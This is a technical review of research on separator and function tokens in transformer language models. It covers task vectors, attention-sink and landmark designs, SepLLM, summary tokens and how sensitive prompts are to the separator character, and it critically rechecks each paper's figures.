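In another test, the researchers kept the examples in the prompt but replaced the arrow's vector with one from a conflicting task. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from the "-ing" task, the model produced the "-ing" form in 95% of cases. When the examples showed the last item of a list and the vector came from the first-item task, the model gave the first item in 78% of cases. The answer mostly matched the vector's task, even though later layers could still attend to the original examples.

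For simple tasks, then, the vector at the last separator largely determines which relation the model applies. It doesn't contain the answer itself, since the same vector yields Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. Hendel and colleagues say they didn't test tasks with several steps or longer answers and can't explain how the vector forms.

### How a task vector could form

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on a much simpler model. The researchers studied transformers with linear attention, which has no softmax, on regression problems. Each problem has a hidden matrix W, and each example consists of three tokens: an input xᵢ, an arrow that starts as a vector of zeros, and an output yᵢ = Wxᵢ.

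They looked for settings of the weights at which the gradient of the loss vanishes, since training can settle there. In the settings they found, the first attention layer joins each input to its output and also writes a weighted sum of the examples into each arrow. Apart from scaling, the arrow then holds

x* = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ and y* = Σᵢ βᵢyᵢ

where the weights βᵢ are learned. In effect, the arrow has become one more example, blended from the real ones. If we patch it into a prompt without examples, the model treats it as the only example it has. A single attention layer then predicts, again apart from scaling,

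ŷ = y*(x* · x)

for a query x, so every prediction is a multiple of y*.

Such a vector can't represent a task that turns x into y and also y into x, unless y = x or y = −x. Both predictions are multiples of y*, so x and y lie on the same line and y = cx for some number c. Mapping x to y and back must return x, but it also multiplies x by c², so c is 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with prompts such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model has to switch the case of each letter. In each cell below, the first number is the accuracy with ten examples in the prompt and the second is the accuracy with a task vector:

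| Task | Forward | Backward | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |

Task vectors fail on mixed tasks, as predicted, except for copying a letter (0.98) and naming an antonym (0.73, against 0.83 with examples). Dong and colleagues identify copying with c = 1 and antonyms with c = −1.

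However, the formula also rules out things that task vectors do well, such as naming capitals. If every prediction were a multiple of one vector, a task vector couldn't give Paris for one country and Tokyo for another, because the vectors for the two cities don't lie on one line. A language model must therefore use the task vector to select knowledge in its weights, and the regression model has no such knowledge. The failure on mixed tasks may also have a simpler cause. The saved vector comes from a prompt with a stand-in query, and if that query is a lower-case letter, the vector may encode "make it upper case" instead of "switch the case". Its answers would then be right about half the time.

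The idea that the arrow blends the examples has more direct support. In layer 12 of the language model, the final arrow drew on the outputs of all the examples, and patching the vector worked best in the next layer, layer 13. Changing a later example also altered the vector more than changing an earlier one, which matches the weights the theory predicts for causally masked models.

The simplified model solved the regression problems just as well without arrows, so the blend isn't needed there. Dong and colleagues show that the blend becomes useful if training randomly deletes tokens, because the arrows then serve as backup copies of the examples. They suggest that other disturbances during training have a similar effect in language models.

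If every arrow holds its own blend, patching all the arrows in a prompt should work better than patching only the last. In Llama-13B with four examples, patching all of them raised average accuracy slightly, from 84.7% to 85.6% overall and from 70.4% to 72.5% on two-way tasks.

### The position matters more than the symbol

An arrow right before the answer is both a separator and the last token. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) distinguished these two properties by using prompts that start each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They extracted vectors from several of these format tokens in Gemma 3 models and patched each one into the same place in a prompt without examples, using the best layer for each.

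The colon after "A" transferred the task. Most of the other format tokens, including the colon after "Q" and the line break before "A", did not transfer it reliably, although a linear probe could identify the task from their vectors. The two colons are the same symbol, but only the one after "A" comes right before an answer, so the model seems to assemble a usable task vector where one is needed. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3 models.

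More examples in the prompt made the vector at the final colon more effective on 12 of 14 simple tasks. The other two involved counting the colours or fruits in a short list. On these, even with 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Counting may depend on intermediate steps that one vector can't carry.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, replaced the vector at a single position of a Llama-3.2-3B prompt, either the last token of the examples or the first token of the query. This never transferred a task in any of the 28 layers, even though a probe identified the task perfectly at one of those positions. The finding appears to contradict the 2023 result, but they did not test the separator right before the answer.

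Their other results fit well with a task vector that forms late in the prompt. When they replaced the layer 8 vectors at the outputs of all five examples, in 94% of cases the model put a word in capitals when it should have repeated it. Replacing the vectors at the output of only one example had no effect. By layer 16, the intervention had almost no effect, as we would expect if later tokens already held the information. This was one of the most successful pairs of tasks, though, and the average success rate over all 56 pairs was only 16.7%.

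*Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that removing the format tokens from the examples also hurts accuracy, usually more than removing content words or stopwords. It also reports that information flows from the content words into the format tokens. As with deleting punctuation, though, removing these tokens provides weaker evidence than patching.

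The vector at the final colon may also matter more for expressing an answer than for working it out. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) studied classification prompts such as "I like this movie. Sentiment:". To answer correctly, the model needs the vectors at the colon to differ between positive and negative reviews, and to differ along the direction that distinguishes the words "positive" and "negative" in its output.

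In Llama2-70B, the representations of the two kinds of review became separable in early layers but aligned with the output words only in later ones. Adding examples to the prompt hardly affected the separation but greatly improved the alignment. On these tasks, the model could already tell the reviews apart without examples. The examples, and task vectors extracted from them, mainly helped the model turn that distinction into the right words.

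Harder tasks seem to need more than one vector at one separator. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact formula for how the examples change the output of an attention head:

u = wu′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output without the examples, w is the share of attention that remains on other tokens, and b is what the head retrieves from the examples. This is the split used earlier for a single separator, applied to all the examples together. Adding a fixed vector can imitate b but not w, because w scales an output that depends on the query.

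Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over several queries and applied them at every layer and position of a prompt without examples. Across eight tasks, including school mathematics, this worked better overall than task vectors and similar methods. Lexical tasks left less room for improvement because task vectors already recovered much of the benefit of the examples. A few positions and layers mattered most, but they differed between tasks, so the final separator isn't always the best place to look.

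### Forcing attention onto function tokens

If function tokens are important for recall, a model might recall more when it attends to them more. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this by adding a constant δ to the attention logit of every article, common preposition and punctuation mark, in all heads and layers. They tried values of δ up to 2.0. They report that the largest value raised attention to function tokens by 16% to 24%, with these effects on performance:

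| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | None that was significant |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | None that was significant |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at 10 to 30 tokens, up to 1.5 points worse at 40 to 90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

The harm to the 3-billion-parameter model is doubtful. It was greatest at δ = 0.1, which changes the odds of attending to a function token by only 11%, and the result comes from only two seeds. The paper also doesn't define what the points measure. Its only formula for "degradation" describes how attention falls with distance, and if the points measure that, the experiment didn't measure recall.

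The reported rise in attention is surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies its exponential by e², or about 7.4. If function tokens together receive a share F of a head's attention, the bias multiplies the weight of each one by

7.39 / (1 + 6.39F)

| Share of attention on function tokens before the bias | Factor by which each one's weight grows |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 |
| 25% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
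| 80% | 1.2 |

The rise could be as small as 16% to 24% only if function tokens already received about 80% of the attention. That is unlikely in models like these, where the first token alone often takes a large share.

The explanation may be that Dangal and Shakya averaged over all tokens, not just function tokens. Their baseline for OPT-1.3B is 0.0113, which another table in the paper lists as the average attention to any token five positions back. Suppose function tokens receive a quarter of all attention, but a third of the attention that goes five positions back. With δ = 2, each function token's weight would be multiplied by 2.8 and each content token's would fall by about 60%. The average over all tokens at that distance would rise by 20%, which is in the reported range. In that case the intervention was much stronger than the paper suggests, and a null result can't be explained by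 the intervention being too weak.

The researchers checked the shift in attention only at five tokens, and they caution that an attention sink might have absorbed the bias at longer distances. This is less of a worry because, within a head, the bias multiplies the weight of every function token by the same factor at any distance, unless changes in earlier layers alter the logits. A sink doesn't reduce this factor. But the absolute shift at long range would be small, because in OPT-1.3B a token 80 positions back receives only about 0.2% of the attention.

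### Do hidden states matter more than attention?

Dangal and Shakya conclude that a function token helps because of the information in its hidden state (the residual vector at that token), and that the amount of attention it gets matters little. This contrast is partly false, because a later token can read a function token's vector only by attending to it. Their test can show that more attention to all function tokens at once doesn't improve performance. A constant bias boosts every "the" and every comma equally, so it doesn't help a head pick out the one comma that holds the relevant information, and it takes attention away from content words.

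The experiment also leaves the function token hypothesis largely untested. The hypothesis concerns what a function token collects from the context to predict the next token, which depends on how it attends to other tokens. The bias instead changes the attention that function tokens receive. For the same reason, the experiment is also a poor test of the final arrow's role in "France →", because the arrow's vector determines the first token of the answer without any other token attending to it. A more relevant test would prevent function tokens from attending to particular earlier words.

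A second experiment in the paper measures recall directly. The models read four sentences about invented names, separated by filler text, and then a cue for one of them. A model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, which happens 25% of the time by chance. Dangal and Shakya report that the fall of attention with distance doesn't predict success, but their figures at 80 tokens suggest otherwise:

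| Model | Fall in average attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Success at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Between LLaMA-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B, the model whose attention falls less does better. This is what the fall in attention would predict, although the paper says it contradicts that prediction. These results don't count against attention as the cause, but three models that also differ in size and design can't establish it.

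### Adding commas

Dangal and Shakya had more success inserting new commas than increasing attention to existing tokens. They placed a comma wherever one content word directly followed another, as a rough way to find clause boundaries, and measured how the probability of a later target word changed. For comparison, they inserted the same number of random content words at random positions.

Inserted commas hurt predictions less than random words did, most consistently when the target was 40 to 80 tokens away, but commas didn't improve predictions in either GPT-2 or OPT-1.3B. In GPT-2 at 80 tokens, commas lowered the target's probability by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for random words. This is unsurprising, since a stray comma is less likely than a stray word to make a sentence nonsensical. The commas and random words also went in different places, so the comparison can't separate the effect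 of the comma from that of its position.

Commas inserted every 10 or 20 tokens were less effective than commas placed between content words, which suggests that a comma's location matters. However, the rule for finding boundaries would also put commas inside phrases such as "stone bridge". In a separate test, replacing punctuation with line breaks almost never did more damage than replacing the same number of content words, perhaps because line breaks can serve much the same function as punctuation.

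Only LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to benefit from the commas. At a distance of 50 tokens, the target word moved up by an average of 3,294 places in the model's ranking of its 128,000 possible tokens, compared with 280 places after random insertions. The probabilities changed by only around 0.00001, so most of this movement was probably among words with very low probabilities.

Dangal and Shakya explain the contrast with the attention bias by noting that an added comma creates a new vector, which can gather information from the text before it, while the bias only redirects attention to existing vectors. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by inserting the comma and then stopping later tokens from attending to it. If the improvement disappeared, that would show that it depends on later tokens attending to the comma's vector.

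## What happens when a model is made to route information through separators?

In an ordinary model, one attention head can attend to a full stop without retrieving much from it, while another uses it to retrieve information about the preceding text. Later tokens can usually attend to the original words as well. Some researchers have built models in which a separator has one fixed function, such as replacing the text before it. These models show what a separator can do after suitable training and what is lost when the model can no longer attend to the text directly, but they aren't evidence of what separators do in ordinary models.

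### Landmarks that select a block

*Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers* (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023) introduced Landmark Attention, an early design of this kind. The method inserts a landmark token after every 50 tokens of text and trains the model to use it as a gate to those 50 tokens.

To do this, they replace the ordinary softmax with a grouped one. A token has a logit zⱼ for each ordinary token it can see and a logit ℓ_b for the landmark of each earlier block b. Each earlier block first gets a share of the attention:

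g_b = exp(ℓ_b) / (Σ exp(zᵢ) + Σ exp(ℓ_c))

The first sum runs over the visible tokens of the current block, and the second over the landmarks of all earlier blocks. A separate softmax inside block b then divides its share among its tokens:

aⱼ = g_b · exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵢ), with the sum running over the tokens of block b

The weight on a token in the current block is exp(zⱼ) divided by the same denominator as in g_b. Landmarks always have a weight of zero, so the weights on the ordinary tokens sum to one.

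Suppose there are two earlier blocks of two words each, and the attending token is the first in its own block. If all logits are equal, each earlier block gets a third of the attention, and each earlier word gets a sixth. Now give the first block's landmark a logit of 3 and the second block's landmark a logit of 0:

| Token | Logit | Share within block | Block's share | Final weight | Weight in an ordinary softmax |
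|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block, first word | 2 | 0.881 | 0.844 | 0.743 | 0.379 |
| First block, second word | 0 | 0.119 | 0.844 | 0.101 | 0.051 |
| Second block, first word | 2 | 0.881 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.379 |
| Second block, second word | 0 | 0.119 | 0.042 | 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Attending token | 1 | none | none | 0.114 | 0.139 |

The two words with a logit of 2 match the query equally well, but the one in the first block gets 20 times the weight of the other. An attention sink can't have this effect, because it scales all the other weights by the same factor. Landmarks change the ratios between words in different blocks, so they can help a head pick out the right passage.

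A landmark doesn't fit any of the three roles defined by a separator's value vector. Its value never reaches another token, so setting it to zero or swapping it would change nothing. But its key has to contain information about its block, or the model couldn't select the right block. All landmarks start from the same embedding, so this information must come from the text they attend to. A landmark works like an index entry, and an experiment that tested only value vectors would miss this role.

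At inference, the model compares each query with the landmarks, picks the few blocks with the highest scores, and loads only their tokens from memory. With 50-token blocks, this reduces the number of comparisons almost fifty-fold. A 12-layer model trained this way had a perplexity of 16.23 on 512-token passages from books while attending to about 360 tokens at a time. A standard model had a perplexity of 16.12 when attending to all 512 tokens and 16.76 when limited to 360, so retrieving blocks avoided most of the increase caused by the shorter context.

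Mohtashami and Jaggi also fine-tuned LLaMA 7B with landmarks on 512-token texts, then hid a random number in up to 32,000 tokens of filler. The original model failed soon after the text exceeded its training length of 2,048 tokens, while the landmark version still found the number with high accuracy. This is an easy test because the filler repeated the same few sentences about grass and sky. A text full of similar numbers would have better tested whether a landmark's key can identify the right block.

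In another version, a token at the very start of the text controls whether the model uses stored blocks. High attention to this token means the model needs earlier text, whereas in ordinary models, high attention to the BOS token usually means a head has nothing to retrieve. Ignoring the stored blocks whenever the token's share of attention fell below 0.3 eliminated 57% of retrievals and raised perplexity only from 16.38 to 16.43. Ignoring them every time raised it to 19.49. This token's key, like a BOS token's, is the same in every text, so the decision to retrieve depends entirely on the query and the competing logits.

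### Keeping separators and dropping the words

Landmark Attention keeps the original words and uses landmarks only to find them. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discards most of the words and relies on the separators in their place. In every layer, a token can attend only to the first few tokens of the text, all earlier separators, which include common punctuation marks and line breaks, and the n most recent tokens. In the string "ABC,DE.FG", with one initial token and n = 2, G can attend to A, the comma, the full stop, F and itself, but not to B, C, D or E.

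They first applied this mask to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any further training. The comparison includes StreamingLLM, which keeps only the initial tokens and the recent window, and a control that keeps every fourth or fifth token instead of the separators:

| Tokens in view | GSM8K accuracy | Cache used | MMLU accuracy | Cache used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.3% | 100% | 65.7% | 100% |
| Latest 256 and separators | 77.2% | 47.4% | 64.7% | 44.6% |
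| Latest 256 and every 4th token | 72.3% | 49.1% | 62.9% | 53.3% |
| Latest 256 and every 5th token | 70.4% | 45.6% | 62.3% | 50.2% |
| Latest 380 | 70.9% | 47.5% | 63.4% | 52.5% |
| Latest 256 | 67.6% | 31.9% | 62.1% | 37.7% |

(The paper also gives 26.0% for the cache in the last row on GSM8K, but only 31.9% is consistent with the results for every fourth and fifth token.)

Based on the cache sizes, separators make up about 23% of the tokens outside the window on GSM8K, so each one replaces only three or four other tokens. On MMLU they make up 11%, so each one replaces about eight. Accuracy also fell more on MMLU, by 1.0 points compared with 0.1 on GSM8K.

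Chen and colleagues conclude that separators contain the information in their segments. The comparison with every fourth token shows that separators are more useful than other tokens per unit of memory, but not why. Dropping separators also removes tokens where heads may put attention they don't need elsewhere, which could reduce accuracy even if the separators stored nothing.

Another result suggests that gradual loss of stored text is an incomplete explanation. With four kinds of separator visible, GSM8K accuracy was 76.9% and the cache was 37.9% of its normal size. With only two kinds, the cache shrank slightly to 36.4%, but accuracy fell to 70.4%, a large drop from hiding about 2% of the distant tokens. Those tokens may store something essential, or many heads may depend on them for some other reason.

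The benchmarks also demand little recall of distant text. A school mathematics problem and its solution usually fit within 256 tokens, so the model can still attend to the whole problem directly. Most of the text beyond its direct reach is the worked examples at the start of the prompt, which mainly show what kind of answer to give. That general information is easier to retain than a particular number from one of the examples.

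Chen and colleagues tested exact recall by hiding a sentence in a long text, and report that SepLLM usually retrieved it while StreamingLLM failed. They take this as proof of compression, since the model no longer has the hidden sentence's keys and values. But the first two and last two layers kept full attention in the Llama-3-8B test, as did the first and last layers in a test of a smaller model, so those layers could attend to the hidden sentence directly.

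### Training with the mask from the start

An unmodified model can use only what its separators already contain. Training with the mask favors storing more in them, because later tokens have no direct access to distant words. Chen and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter Pythia models on about 300 billion tokens with different masks. One of their tests, LAMBADA, measures how well a model predicts the last word of a short passage, a word that often appears earlier in the passage.

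| Tokens in view during training and testing | Average cache used | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 33.3% |
| Latest 64 | 15.3% | 26.7% |
| Latest 64 and separators | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| Latest 64 and separators, with full attention in first and last layers | 37.8% | 32.8% |
| Latest 128 and separators | 32.3% | 33.2% |

Adding separators to the 64-token window recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. Direct access to distant text helped more, whether through two layers with full attention or a window long enough to cover most of the passage. So even a model trained with separators as its main link to distant text had trouble retrieving a specific word through them.

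The unmodified Llama model recovered nearly all of its loss on GSM8K, but this doesn't mean that training makes separators worse at storing text. The Llama model is 50 times larger, had a window four times as long, and was tested on a task that needs less exact recall.

In trained models, this restriction does little harm to performance. Chen and colleagues report that a model with the mask needed 28% less computation than a standard one to reach the same training loss. An existing model can also adapt quickly. After 500 steps of fine-tuning with the mask, the base version of Llama-3-8B scored 56.0% on GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for the original. The original had no fine-tuning, so the extra training may account for the gain.

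### Moving reasoning steps into line breaks

A softer way to make a model use separators is to weaken attention to the words instead of blocking it. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sep-Latent*, do this for models that solve mathematics problems step by step. Their training examples contain short calculations, such as 16−3−4=9 and 9×2=18, each followed by a line break. During training, they multiply the attention weight on every token in the steps by a factor γ and leave the line breaks alone:

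âⱼ = γaⱼ if token j belongs to a step, and âⱼ = aⱼ otherwise

The factor starts at 1 and falls to a fixed value, 0.25 in the best model, during the first of three passes through the data. If a head puts 80% of its attention on the steps and 20% on the line breaks, a factor of 0.25 reduces the steps' combined weight to 20%, the same as the line breaks'. As defined in the paper, the weights no longer sum to one, so the head's output may also shrink.

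The final model doesn't write out any steps. It passes its last-layer vector through a small network, feeds the result back in as the next input, and repeats this until it produces a marker that ends the reasoning. To teach the model to do this, Xu and colleagues also use distillation, which trains these "latent" vectors to match the vectors at the line breaks in the written version. Distillation also matches the vectors at the answer. Attention is no longer weakened at inference.

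The results for Llama-3.2-1B show what each part of the training contributes:

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K-Aug | Mean of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened attention and distillation | 56.8% | 57.9% |
| Distillation only | 50.7% | 54.6% |
| Weakened attention only | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| Neither | 37.6% | 33.6% |
| Written steps | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| Answers only, with no steps | 28.8% | 28.0% |

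Only the combination of weakened attention and distillation matches the model that writes out its steps, using an average of 5.4 tokens instead of 25.3. Xu and colleagues argue that without weakened attention, the line breaks fail to capture the reasoning and distillation adds noise. But distillation alone still improved accuracy by 13.1 points over using neither. Weakened attention alone added 9.6 points, and the two together added 19.2, which is less than the sum of their separate effects.

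The ablation is indirect evidence of storage. If weakened attention moves the content of the steps into the line breaks, the latent vectors have a better target to match, which would explain the 6.1 points it adds to distillation. But weakened attention also makes the answer depend less on the written words, so the answer's vectors may be easier to reproduce without those words. The distillation loss, as written in the paper, also compares sums over all positions, so it doesn't require each latent vector to match a particular line break. Swapping the line breaks' vectors between two problems when the steps are written out would test storage more directly.

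Giving up written steps lowered accuracy on GSM8K-Aug from 71.5% to 64.7% for the 3-billion-parameter version and from 71.7% to 68.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### A summary token after every eight tokens

*Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a separator can store text. Its design for long contexts divides the text into chunks of eight tokens and inserts a summary token after each one. A summary token can attend only to its own chunk. An ordinary token can attend to the current chunk, the previous 128 chunks, and the summary tokens of all earlier chunks. Distant text therefore takes up an eighth of its usual space in the cache.

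Every layer works this way in the pure version, while the hybrid version keeps full attention in one layer out of four. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid version's cache took up 6.47 GB instead of 18.6 GB. The full-attention layers account for most of that 6.47 GB.

The OneRec Team adapted Qwen3-4B to both versions by training it on another 85 billion tokens. At first, they also trained it to reproduce the outputs of the original full-attention model. They then tested recall in texts of 128,000 tokens. The last column shows a hybrid model without summary tokens, which has the same window and the same share of full-attention layers:

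| Task | Full attention | Pure | Hybrid | Hybrid without summary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one hidden fact | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Find several values | 88.1% | 83.8% | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Trace a chain of variables | 60.5% | 65.5% | 90.5% | 42.5% |
| Name the most frequent words | 51.7% | 72.5% | 65.8% | 33.3% |

The hybrid model's perfect score in the first row is weak evidence about summary tokens, because the version without them did almost as well. The pure model's 97.5% is much better evidence, because that model has no full-attention layers. In it, a distant fact can reach the answer only through summary tokens or by passing from one ordinary token to the next. Ordinary tokens can carry it at most about 1,030 tokens per layer, or 37,000 over 36 layers. If the facts are spread evenly over the text, more than two-thirds of them are farther away than that, so the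 model must have retrieved them through summary tokens.

The pure model did worse than full attention at finding several exact values, but much better at naming the most frequent words. This is plausible because a summary can keep a rough record of a passage more easily than every detail. Judging by the scores, each task had only about 40 questions, so small differences mean little. The training data also included texts in the style of long-context tests, which may have raised all the scores.

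Performance drops more in models trained from scratch. With 1.9 billion parameters, the pure version scored 5.6 to 9.5 points below full attention on RULER, a set of long-context tests, at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The hybrid version beat full attention at every length, and at 128,000 tokens it scored 65.4%, versus 58.0% for the hybrid without summary tokens. Summary tokens and full attention therefore seem to complement each other.

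Tokens designed to store information can also become attention sinks. In one example the report analyses, deep layers of both versions concentrate attention on the earliest summary tokens, and in the pure version on just two of them. The model may put surplus attention on these tokens because it has no dedicated token for it.

### A sink token that passes on nothing

A dedicated attention sink can improve a model even if it stores no information from other tokens. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Token Is Enough* using diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over repeated passes. The attention sinks in these models move from one pass to the next because the set of masked tokens changes. The researchers added a token that every other token can attend to but that attends only to itself, so it can't store information from the others.

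They then forced the token's value vector to zero in every layer, which also ruled out a label. These are the results for models with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens:

| Benchmark | No added token | Added sink token | Added token with zero value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 44.7% | 55.5% | 55.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 27.1% | 32.2% | 32.9% |
| RACE (reading) | 31.3% | 33.8% | 32.9% |
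| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 35.2% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 55.3% | 63.4% | 64.1% |

The mean rose from 38.7% to 46.8% with the sink token, and to 46.9% when the token's value was set to zero. The benefit must therefore come from the token's key, which lets heads reduce what they take from the other tokens. Adding four tokens worked no better than adding one, whereas we might expect more tokens to help if they carried information. The token worked about as well at the end of the text as at the start.

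The benefit varied by model and test. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, ARC-Easy rose by only 2.7 points, and RACE and LAMBADA didn't improve. In a smaller model trained from scratch, LAMBADA rose from 29.3% to 47.2%, while ARC-Challenge fell from 25.1% to 22.4%. None of these tests measures recall over long distances, so they don't show whether giving attention a resting place improves it.

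The gains are consistent with earlier experiments in which masking the strongest sinks in diffusion models did little damage. Those models had learned to work with sinks that moved, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained theirs with a stable sink, so the other tokens no longer had to serve as sinks too.

### One vector that reproduces a whole text

At the other extreme, a single vector at the start of the context can store more than a thousand tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) keeps a language model's weights fixed and adjusts one input vector until the model can reproduce a given text from it. The method starts with the text's first token and adds one token at a time until the model can no longer reproduce them all perfectly. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vector stored an average of 1,438 tokens.

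The researchers optimise this vector in advance for the text that follows it, so it can store that text, which an ordinary first token cannot do. The experiment therefore measures how much one vector can hold but not how much a separator would collect through attention.

The vector also becomes an attention sink, receiving 20% to 60% of the attention in some layers. This may be partly because it occupies position 0, where BOS tokens usually become sinks. Tarasov and colleagues tested whether this attention matters by preventing all other tokens from attending to the vector in chosen layers. Blocking attention in a single early layer greatly reduced the model's ability to reproduce the text, but blocking it in any one of the late layers, where the vector received the most attention, had little effect. The model reads the stored text mainly in the early layers, and the later attention seems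 to retrieve little.

Exact storage harms the model's other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues put the vector in front of the original text, so the model had the same information twice. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy. On a version of MMLU in which the model had to write its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm. Blocking attention to the optimised vector in the first several layers restored HellaSwag accuracy, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The vector seems to contain what the model needs to recite the text, but in a form that interferes with using the text normally.

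The model also needs enough layers to unpack what the vector holds. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained it. With one layer, the model could reproduce an average of 119 tokens from a vector. With four layers it could reproduce 304, and the full model could reproduce 774. Later tokens have fewer layers in which to unpack a separator, because the separator first needs some layers to gather the text.

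### What the designs lose in exact recall

| Design | Role that the results support | Exact recall of distant text |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark Attention | Index, through the key alone | Possible if the model selects the right block |
| SepLLM | Store or resting place | Not established without full-attention layers |
| Sep-Latent | Possibly a store | No written steps left to consult |
| Pure summary attention | Store | Good for one fact, somewhat weaker for several |
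| Sink token with zero value | Resting place | Unaffected by design, since the words stay in view |
| Optimised input vector | Store | Perfect, but at the expense of other abilities |

Landmark Attention loses the least information, because the model can always reload the original keys and values. It mainly loses information about position. To handle texts longer than those in training, it treats most older blocks as having the same position when choosing which to retrieve, so it can find an old passage by its content but not by its place in the text.

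A model that discards the words has a harder problem, because a separator must record a detail before any later token needs it. Mohtashami and Jaggi raise this objection to compressed memories in general. They cite Mu and colleagues, whose model summarised prompts in "gist" tokens but couldn't recall specific details that it should have copied into its output.

Shorter segments reduce this problem because each separator has less text to summarize. In tests of the hybrid summary model, increasing the chunk size from 8 tokens to 64 lowered the average recall score from 83.0% to 77.8%, even though a quarter of the layers could still attend to every token.

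## How does changing the separators in a prompt change what is retrieved?

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it or edit its vectors, but they can choose the separators in their prompts. This choice can matter a great deal, but the reason is harder to identify. Replacing one character changes the separator's keys and values and sometimes how the surrounding text splits into tokens, and these changes affect everything that later layers compute from them.

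### One character between examples

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* tested 30 characters, including the line break, as the separator between the worked examples in a prompt. The examples and the question stayed the same. These are the scores on MMLU, the academic exam, in percent:

| Model | Mean | Best | Worst | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 18.3 |
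| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 65.0 (!) | 40.1 ($) | 25.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.4 | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 16.1 |

(The paper gives Qwen's spread as 23.5, which overlooks its score with the dollar sign.)

The spread is the difference between the scores of the best and worst separators, so one outlier can make it large. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Gemma's spread is 16.4 points, but only 2.4 without the question mark. Scores on MMLU vary more gradually. Even without its two best separators, the exclamation mark and the line break, Llama-3.1-8B's scores range over 10 points.

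According to the paper, changing the separator can also put any model in the lead. Its full results don't support this for the three smaller models on MMLU, at least when all three use the same separator. Qwen comes first with 25 of the characters, Gemma with five and Llama with none.

MMLU says little about retrieval from the prompt, because the knowledge it tests is in the model's weights. The examples mainly show what an answer looks like, and with an unusual separator the model may not recognise where one example ends and the next begins. The researchers tried adding a line that names the separator, with these results:

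| Model and test | Mean without the line | Mean with it | Spread without | Spread with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 39.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 73.7 | 76.5 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 49.7 | 63.9 | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 29.9 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CommonsenseQA | 52.2 | 77.8 | 40.0 | 17.9 |

(The paper's summary table swaps the row labels for MMLU and the gains of the two smaller models. These figures follow its full results.)

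Naming the separator raises the average, but it narrows the spread substantially in only two of these five cases, hardly changes it in another two and widens it considerably in one. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that naming the separator makes models more robust. The gains on CommonsenseQA may also have another cause, because the line that names the separator also introduces what follows as multiple-choice questions with answers. The researchers added this whole line on CommonsenseQA, whereas on MMLU it replaced an existing introduction.

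Some models are barely sensitive to the separator. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary instruction data, its MMLU scores ranged from 57.0% to 58.1% across all 30 characters. They present this only as a baseline for training with varied separators, which produced lower scores and a slightly wider spread. The paper doesn't report the model's scores before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning on ordinary data made it robust. Still, a model of this size can evidently read the examples correctly with any of these separators.

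### The dictionary test

Two other tests in the study depend more on retrieval. In one, a classification task, codes such as "class_00" replace the meaningful labels, so the model can learn what a code stands for only from the examples. On Banking77, a set of questions from bank customers, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

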